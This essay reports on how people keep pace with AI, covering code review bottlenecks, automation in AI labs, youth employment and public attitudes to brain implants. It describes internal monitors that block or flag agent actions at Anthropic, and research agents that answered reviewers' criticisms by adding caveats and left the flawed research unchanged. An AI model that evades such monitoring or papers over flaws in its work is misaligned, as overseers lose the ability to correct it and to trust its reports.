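People pay even less attention to accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, reviewing fewer than 30% of these requests by 2026, compared with about half in early 2024. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any. When people take part, they often tell the agent what to do next instead of judging the code.

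AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, both kinds of code went through the same number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

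### More code than products

Much of the extra code that developers produce with AI tools never reaches a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

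| Output per developer | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people at each later stage. In their model, every stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a lack of the other. If both start at 1 and matter equally (an assumption made here to keep the sum simple), then:

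output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*p*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code and *p* the amount of human effort. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. A person who keeps a fixed part of a job limits a hybrid's speed in much the same way.

The data fit this explanation without proving it. A developer whose customers want two updates a year has little reason to release four. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet. If people have not found them, the scarce human resource is customers' attention, which a faster link between developers and their machines would not increase.

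When people are the bottleneck, they still matter to the result, but their employer also has a reason to work around them. Near the end of the period He and colleagues studied, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The companies that make the AI face the same pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as its Claude models generate more code.

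### Inside the AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of how their own researchers work with AI. Both companies chose what to measure, and outsiders cannot check most of the results.

Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February 2026. AI either collaborates with people or leads in more than 90% of the work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

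When Claude leads, a person makes a high-level request, supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the result. Supervision has also become largely automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or more than 20,000 that month. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of those reached a person. The staff who design the monitors therefore have far more influence over what the agents do than the staff who read the 50 transcripts.

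OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, its agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

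The intervention rate is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's researchers still contribute something, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI said what the interventions were. Spotting a flawed assumption in an experiment contributes much more than typing "that failed, try again", which a simple program could do. Bodkin and colleagues likewise point out that the rate does not distinguish people who understand the code from people who react to its failures.

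An independent test gives a clearer idea of what agents lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of AI use, further computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

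The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for AI use. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of changing the research.

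The tests covered only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since. The tests also compared agents with people, so they don't show how well either would have done with the other's help. The failures do suggest that in mid-2026 a person was still useful for deciding that an approach was hopeless and for knowing when a result was good enough to publish.

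That division of labour closely resembles the one in early computer chess, where the machine handled tactics and the person handled strategy. The pace can become a problem even while the person is still in charge of strategy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

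### From doing the work to setting its goals

Programmers and researchers used to write code themselves, and then began checking code that machines had written. Now that there is too much to check, they increasingly describe what they want and look into the cases that go wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, describing this progression as a series of steps. At the last step, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". He said Anthropic was one step below that and pushing towards it. People outside the laboratories also seem to be handing over bigger pieces of work. Based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical task, judged by what freelancers charge for similar jobs, rose by about 25% in seven months.

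So far, people still set most of the goals. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce for OpenAI's researchers, and the company says that people still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model. If keeping pace means directing events, these researchers may be doing it very well, because a person who can start 16 experiments in a morning has more influence over research than one who spends the week on a single experiment.

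They seem to understand their work less well. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looked at raw code. These are individual remarks, and people are more likely to complain than to report that all is well. But they come from some of the most skilled users of AI, and they are consistent with the review figures.

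Some of the lost understanding used to come from colleagues. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen this year at several teams' office hours for researchers with failed experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have also declined. An agent that fixes the problem in five minutes is better for the experiment, but a researcher who had to explain a problem to an engineer often learned why the system behaved as it did, and the engineer learned what the researchers were trying to do.

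People who only set goals also lose practice, like the hospital buyer who no longer places orders by hand. A researcher who last trained a model herself in 2025 may not know in 2028 which of her requests are easy and which are absurd, so she would depend on the agents to tell her.

Some people are doing more of the work themselves. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the 42 managers increased their output of pull requests by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than any other group. Many had shipped little code before, and AI made it practical for them to do some of the work again. A manager who builds small things with an agent may understand her team's product better than one who only reads reports, but the study did not test this.

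### Fewer places for beginners

Most people who work in these systems still have jobs, but some who would have joined them may not. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from the payroll company ADP to study occupations that are highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The relative decline was 13% in the first version of the study, from August 2025, and larger in later updates.

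The pattern is consistent with AI replacing the tasks that companies give to beginners while leaving the judgement of experienced staff in demand. Remote work could also explain it. People can do most of these jobs from home, but beginners learn a lot by sitting next to a colleague, so companies that went remote after 2020 may have become reluctant to hire people who needed training. Higher interest rates also ended a hiring boom in the technology industry in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

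These explanations lead to different predictions. If remote work is the cause, young people should do just as badly in jobs that people can do from home but AI cannot do well, and the gap should narrow as companies bring staff back to the office. If interest rates are the cause, the gap should narrow when hiring recovers. We would expect the gap to widen as models improve only if AI is the cause. The widening so far somewhat supports the AI explanation, although several causes may be contributing.

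A Federal Reserve analysis of coders of all ages found that, after adjusting for industry-wide changes, their employment was growing about 3 percent more slowly each year than before ChatGPT. If that means three percentage points, there would be about 9 percent fewer coders after three years than otherwise, even without layoffs. One of the analysis's several caveats is that it does not account for all of AI's effects on the wider economy.

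Slower hiring need not raise unemployment. A computer science graduate who cannot find a job as a programmer may become a teacher or a sales engineer. She will not appear in the unemployment figures, even though she has lost her chance to work in a hybrid system. This kind of displacement is easy to miss because it happens to people who never held the job.

It also threatens the supply of people who can check the machines. Today's reviewers learned to judge code by writing it as juniors. A company that hires fewer juniors saves money now but has fewer experienced reviewers years later, when it can try to hire them from a competitor. Since every company can reason this way, the industry may train too few. The shortage would matter much less if machines no longer needed human reviewers by then, and employers may be betting on that.

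### Companies as hybrid minds

Large organisations were hybrid systems long before they used AI agents. The computer scientist Danny Hillis has argued that states and corporations are already hybrid superintelligences, made of people and the information technology that lets them coordinate. They can perceive, remember and plan more than any individual can. Their goals may also differ from those of everyone inside them. For example, a company may keep polluting even though all its employees dislike pollution.

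Companies give advocates of coupling a useful precedent. Nobody at a car company knows how to make every part of a car, yet the cars work, and employees influence the company in many ways. If people can live with organisations that no member fully understands, they may also be able to live as parts of faster hybrids. An engineer at a car company competes successfully with anyone who builds cars alone, so belonging to a hybrid can help a person keep pace in that sense.

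No employee of a car company understands the whole car, but somebody understands the brakes, somebody else understands the paint, and they can explain them to each other. When agents write a company's code and other agents review it, there may be parts that no person understands, and the company can then keep pace while the people in it fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have leverage over institutions that cannot run without them. Replacing most of the staff with agents would also weaken that leverage. Part of it comes from what employees know, since a company that wants to hide a crime usually has to rely on employees who know about it, any of whom may talk to a journalist.

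The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic has outlined, in which people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower figure, each person would do the work of 100. In a 40-hour week, she would have 24 minutes for each job that used to take someone the whole week. She might direct the work well, and she would be coupled to machines more closely than almost anyone is today. The other 9,900 people would have to find a place elsewhere, and neither she nor they would know much about how the work was done.

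Hybrid organisations are evidence that coupling people to machines can produce capable systems, but they offer little evidence that the people in them will understand more. They also give some reason to fear being left behind, mainly for people outside them. Most citizens already influence large companies only as customers and voters, and they depend on employees, regulators and journalists to learn what those companies do. If the employees no longer know, regulators and journalists have fewer people to ask.

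Companies could try to stop this by testing whether their staff still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. Understanding may be spread over a team, but at least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. If nobody can explain one of them, the company must pause the work and any release that depends on it until somebody can.

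Auditors would check only a sample, which would cost much less than reviewing every change. Like the rule that requires two pilots in an airliner, the proposal would have to apply to every competitor. It also doesn't require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. A team could therefore pass if it knew exactly how it had built a system but couldn't predict how the system would behave.

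## Who expects to be coupled, who would accept it, and who would be excluded

Comprehension audits would help people who already work closely with machines. Whether everyone else keeps up depends on which links to machines they are willing to accept and which they can get.

### Surveys about brain implants

The most detailed survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), which asked Americans about computer chips in the brain that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. Only 20% would want one, and 78% would not. Asked about widespread use, 13% thought it would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad idea, and 31% were unsure. Pew questioned 10,260 adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology* (2022).

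American respondents' support for implants depended largely on their purpose. About 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people move, but only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them. Most (62%) expected implants to make people more productive at work, but only 24% expected them to improve people's decisions.

Pew had asked a similar question in an earlier postal survey, which UPI (2016) dates to March 2016. Pew asked about a surgically implanted chip that would greatly improve a person's concentration and ability to process information. Two-thirds of respondents did not want one, and Pew Research Center found that 69% were very or somewhat worried by the idea. The share who refused rose by about 12 percentage points between the two surveys, but Pew also changed the wording, so people may not have become that much more reluctant.

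Later surveys covered other countries. YouGov (2024) asked adults in 17 markets whether they would consider getting a brain chip if the technology became commercially available. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) asked British adults which kinds of BCI they would consider for various purposes. In 2024 the German industry association Bitkom asked people whether they could imagine having a microchip implanted, but did not specify the brain (Aussiedlerbote, *Poll*). The newest figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and concern devices that need no surgery (EconoTimes, *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices for Sleep*).

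| Survey | People | Device | Open to it | Not open to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Brain chip for processing information | 20% | 78% |
| YouGov, 2024 | 500 to 2,002 adults in each of 17 markets | Commercial brain chip | 20% overall, 11% in the US | 76% in the US |
| El-Osta and colleagues, 2023–24 | 806 UK adults | Implant to enhance memory, attention or similar | 13% | 87% did not choose it |
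| El-Osta and colleagues, 2023–24 | The same 806 adults | Non-invasive device for the same purpose | 48% | 52% did not choose it |
| Aussiedlerbote on Bitkom, 2024 | 1,140 people in Germany | Microchip anywhere in the body | 35% | 58% |
| EconoTimes on Andreessen Horowitz, 2026 | 500 US consumers | Non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood | 39% | Not reported |

The survey by El-Osta and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison between an implant and a non-invasive device, because the same people considered both for the same purpose. Nearly four times as many would consider the non-invasive device as would consider the implant. However, 78% said they would consider an implant if they were completely paralysed. Respondents could choose several answers, and El-Osta and colleagues published shares of all answers, which the table converts to shares of people.

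YouGov found the most interest in India, where 38% would consider a chip, but it surveyed only city-dwellers there. In El-Osta and colleagues' survey, 65% of participants had never heard of brain-computer interfaces before, so most were judging something they knew little about.

### Wanting an implant and approving of implants

More of Pew's respondents wanted a chip than thought widespread use would be good for society, so at least 7% of American adults wanted one for themselves but would not call it a good idea for everyone. These views can be consistent, since a chip that puts its owner ahead of her colleagues loses much of its value once they all have one.

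In Britain, half of El-Osta and colleagues' participants agreed that using implants in healthy people is morally wrong, and only 18% disagreed. Most participants came from an online panel, and two-thirds were atheists. In Pew's survey, people with low religious commitment were almost three times as likely as the highly religious to call brain chips a good idea for society, so a more representative British sample might have been more hostile.

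A German experiment seems to point the other way. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,142 people one of 12 descriptions of a futuristic wearable BCI. The device helped with sight, concentration or control of the hands, and it either restored the ability, maintained it, improved it or extended it beyond the usual range. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own intention to use the device at 4.63 on average, and use by others at 5.06.

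The second score is higher partly because it measures something easier to agree with. It averages agreement with three statements: the participant supports other people having access to the device, others would use it, and others should use it. A person can support other people's right to wear a brain sensor and still think society would be better off without such sensors. Participants also judged devices for concentration less fair and less morally right than devices for sight or hand control, and were less willing to use them as a result. Advocates of coupling are therefore proposing the kind of augmentation that participants liked least. Some of the researchers work for Volkswagen, and a second experiment featured BCIs that respond to a driver's workload, so the company may have a commercial interest in the subject.

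### What people already use

People accept weaker coupling, such as using a chatbot, far more readily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven if no one is counted twice. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 59% of American adults had asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, found that 46% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them minimally or not at all.

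Doubts about AI evidently do not stop many people from using a tool that is free to try and easy to close. According to Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026), 58% of Germans use AI and 15% use it daily, but 24% fear that it will make them stupid, and half reject it at work.

Neither is true of an implant, so we can infer little about demand for brain surgery from the popularity of chatbots. There is hardly any actual behaviour to compare with the surveys. Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026) reports that 21 people had Neuralink implants in January 2026, and they were taking part in medical trials.

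The surveys could still underestimate future demand. If a pollster in 1985 had asked people whether they would carry a device that told companies where they were all day, most would presumably have said no. People also give up nothing when they tell a pollster they would refuse an implant that nobody sells. And the questions about personal use didn't cover what people would do once their colleagues had implants, which may affect their choice more than their opinion of the idea today.

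### Forecasts of a merger

Most participants in El-Osta and colleagues' study expected BCIs to become normal in the UK, 31% within ten years and 49% later. The other 20% thought this would never happen.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who has worked at Google, is much more precise. In 2005 he forecast human-level AI for 2029 and a merger of people and machines for 2045, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. On this schedule, machines would match people 16 years before the merger, so people would need weaker forms of coupling to keep up in between. It is too early to check either date, but one of his older forecasts about the link between people and computers was wrong. In 1999 he expected that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it, but in 2009 they were still typing.

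In 2017 Elon Musk told the writer Tim Urban that people with no disability might be able to use a brain interface in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on results in patients. Eight years passed in 2025, and the later date of 2027 looks out of reach because Neuralink is still running small trials. The company's present aim, as quoted by Pew Research Center, is to help patients today and "unlock human potential tomorrow", with no date given.

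Other forecasts are hard to prove wrong because their timing is vague. Andreessen Horowitz expects brain devices to become a consumer category within its report authors' lifetimes, which could mean 50 years. The firm invests in technology companies, so it would benefit if customers and other investors believed this sooner. According to an article republished by SoylentNews (2026), technology entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told his audience at the 2026 TED conference that they would each choose to have a chip in the brain in the not-so-distant future.

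Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (unrelated to Musk) collected essays from experts on how people might adapt to AI. In one essay, Smart (2026) expects a "symbiotic fusion" that needs no implant. Each person would have a personal AI that knows their values, acts for them while they sleep and answers to them rather than to a company. Smart is president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation and has long promoted the idea that technological change is speeding up, but he has a less obvious financial stake than Musk or Andreessen Horowitz.

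Smart expects AI that people run and control locally to be more capable than the big companies' systems by 2031, a projection he attributes to the research group Epoch AI. He says local computing for AI is growing 20-fold a year and centralised computing fivefold. At those rates, the ratio of local to centralised computing would grow fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. But a million small models can have more computing power in total than one large model and still fail at a problem the large one can solve. If the best systems stay in the data centres, Smart's personal AIs will be weaker than the machines they are supposed to protect people from.

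### Too few surgeons, suppliers and owners

If close coupling did work, some people would get it long before others. Those still waiting could then fall behind other people as well as machines. Many people expect such inequality. In Pew's survey, 57% thought brain chips would widen the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, and 10% thought they would narrow it. The Standard reported that most respondents to a 2020 survey by the security company Kaspersky felt that only the rich would have access to augmentation.

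At first, surgical capacity might limit access more than money does. Infostart describes an operation in which a robot took almost five hours to place one Neuralink implant. If a surgical team could do two such operations a day, 250 days a year, a thousand teams would place 500,000 implants a year. In a YouGov survey, 11% of Americans said they would consider a chip. That is about 30 million adults, and the thousand teams would need about 60 years to reach them all.

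If each implant lasted ten years, the surgical teams would never catch up, because they would eventually spend all their time on replacements. Only 5 million people could have a working implant at once. Cutting the operation to an hour would raise that to 25 million, but many of the surgeons needed would otherwise be treating patients.

Countries could also exclude one another. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Brain implant rivalry*, report a warning from American national security analysts that China is overtaking the United States in manufacturing implants, collecting data and bringing products to market. The analysts suggest this could affect military capabilities. Governments that see implants as a matter of national security might subsidise them at home and restrict their export, as they already do with advanced computer chips. A rich person in a country with no manufacturer could then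 find it harder to get an implant than a poorer person in a country that has one.

A 2026 article in *Science China Information Sciences*, as summarised in Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, starts from the premise that AI changes within months while the brain has hardly changed in 300,000 years. It supports using technology to develop human abilities faster than evolution can. But if only wealthy people can afford advanced cognitive support, inequality would extend from incomes to mental and physical abilities, which the article calls "biological-technological stratification". Control of the technology would depend partly on scarce materials and supply chains.

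A class divide based on who can buy implants would be harder to reverse than ordinary inequality. A poor student can sometimes rise by outperforming a rich one at school, but she would have less chance of doing so if the rich student had bought a better memory. So far, no implant has improved a healthy person's memory or judgement enough to create such a divide.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who will own the computers that run uploaded minds, and who will get to merge at all. Torres answers that technology billionaires will never let the masses join them, and cites their gated communities, bunkers and hopes of leaving for Mars. Sam Altman's plans are personal as well as commercial, because he has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

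A billionaire who owned an uploading business would have reason to welcome customers, since technology companies have usually grown rich by selling to as many people as possible. Ownership would still matter, because even a welcome customer would depend on the company for as long as she existed, like the person whose memory runs on a rented server. In Handelsblatt's *Sollen Hirnsignale künftig mit dem Handy verschmelzen, Herr Faisal?*, the neurotechnology researcher Aldo Faisal raises a milder version of this problem, that a company might have a monopoly over a device to which the user's brain has gradually adapted.

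### Falling prices and public payment

Smart responds to fears about inequality by saying that AI is becoming cheap or even free. He cites an estimate, again attributed to Epoch AI, that the cost of machine "thinking" has fallen by a factor of 40 to 100 every year for five years. At the lower rate, work that costs $100 this year would cost $2.50 next year. This is a good reason to expect that nearly everyone will have an AI adviser, though the newest and most capable systems may remain expensive.

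The falling price of electronics is a poor reason to expect everyone to have an implant, because the five hours of a surgical team's time and the care a patient needs afterwards do not get cheaper. The price argument would apply to close coupling only if a device worked well without surgery.

Governments could pay instead, as many do for cochlear implants. El-Osta and colleagues found that 67% of participants wanted the health service or insurers to cover BCIs for medical purposes. Only 18% wanted the government or insurers to pay for healthy people's BCIs, and 57% were opposed. If policy followed these views, patients would get implants based on need, but healthy people would get them only if they could afford them.

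Opinion might change if implants became necessary for ordinary life. States pay for schools partly because a person who cannot read cannot do most jobs. But voters would probably want proof that implants were equally necessary, and by then early buyers could have had an advantage for years.

Smart also expects personal AIs to help people see the value of universal basic services, a basic income and "basic equity". These might keep people comfortable without giving them any influence over what machines do. The *Science China* article addresses control more directly by proposing international oversight that draws on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory, so that the world depends less on a handful of companies.

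### The cost of refusing

If implants were cheap or free, people who did not want one might have to accept it anyway. Phoenix told his TED audience that after a colleague got a chip, they would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, but would eventually give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". In Pew's survey, 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if the chips became widespread.

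Suppose two equally good lawyers compete for a promotion worth $100,000. An implant costs $10,000, including the pain and risk, and a lawyer with one always beats a rival without one.

- If neither gets an implant, each has an even chance, worth $50,000.
- If only one does, she gains $90,000 and her rival gets nothing.
- If both do, each again has an even chance, now worth $40,000 after the cost.

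Each lawyer does better with the implant whatever the other decides, but if both buy it, each ends up $10,000 worse off than if neither had. Their clients may gain if the implant makes them better lawyers, so the race isn't always wasteful. But buying the implant would not show that either lawyer was glad it existed. For the same reason, rising sales would not prove that the people who told Pew they did not want a chip had changed their minds.

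Susan Schneider called the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted", and said that AI should instead protect privacy and help people flourish. Her objection to that goal does not remove the pressure on a lawyer whose rival has already had the operation. Removing that pressure would take a rule that binds both lawyers.

Existing rules cover only part of the problem. Pew notes that some American states have banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implants. Under such a law, a manager can't order the operation, but she can still put pressure on workers by promoting whoever does the most work. Pressure can also come from the loss of alternatives. Drivers aren't required to own a smartphone, but those without one have trouble using a car park that only accepts payment through an app.

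Religious people and women would probably refuse implants more often than others. In Pew's survey, 81% of highly religious Americans said that brain chips meddle with nature and cross a line, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. Across YouGov's markets, 15% of women and 25% of men would consider a chip. An implant that worked could therefore push both groups out of competitive jobs even if the state provided it for free.

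Some workers already face pressure to use AI tools. At the software company whose chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests per engineer, most engineers effectively had to use AI, because few could have doubled their output without it. The half of Germans who reject AI at work would find it hard to refuse it there.

The *Science China* article proposes that users have the right to disconnect a device at any moment, and 59% of Pew's respondents said that being able to turn a chip's effects on and off would make widespread use more acceptable. An off switch protects users who dislike what the device does to them, but it does much less for those whose jobs depend on leaving it on, unless the law also protects their jobs.
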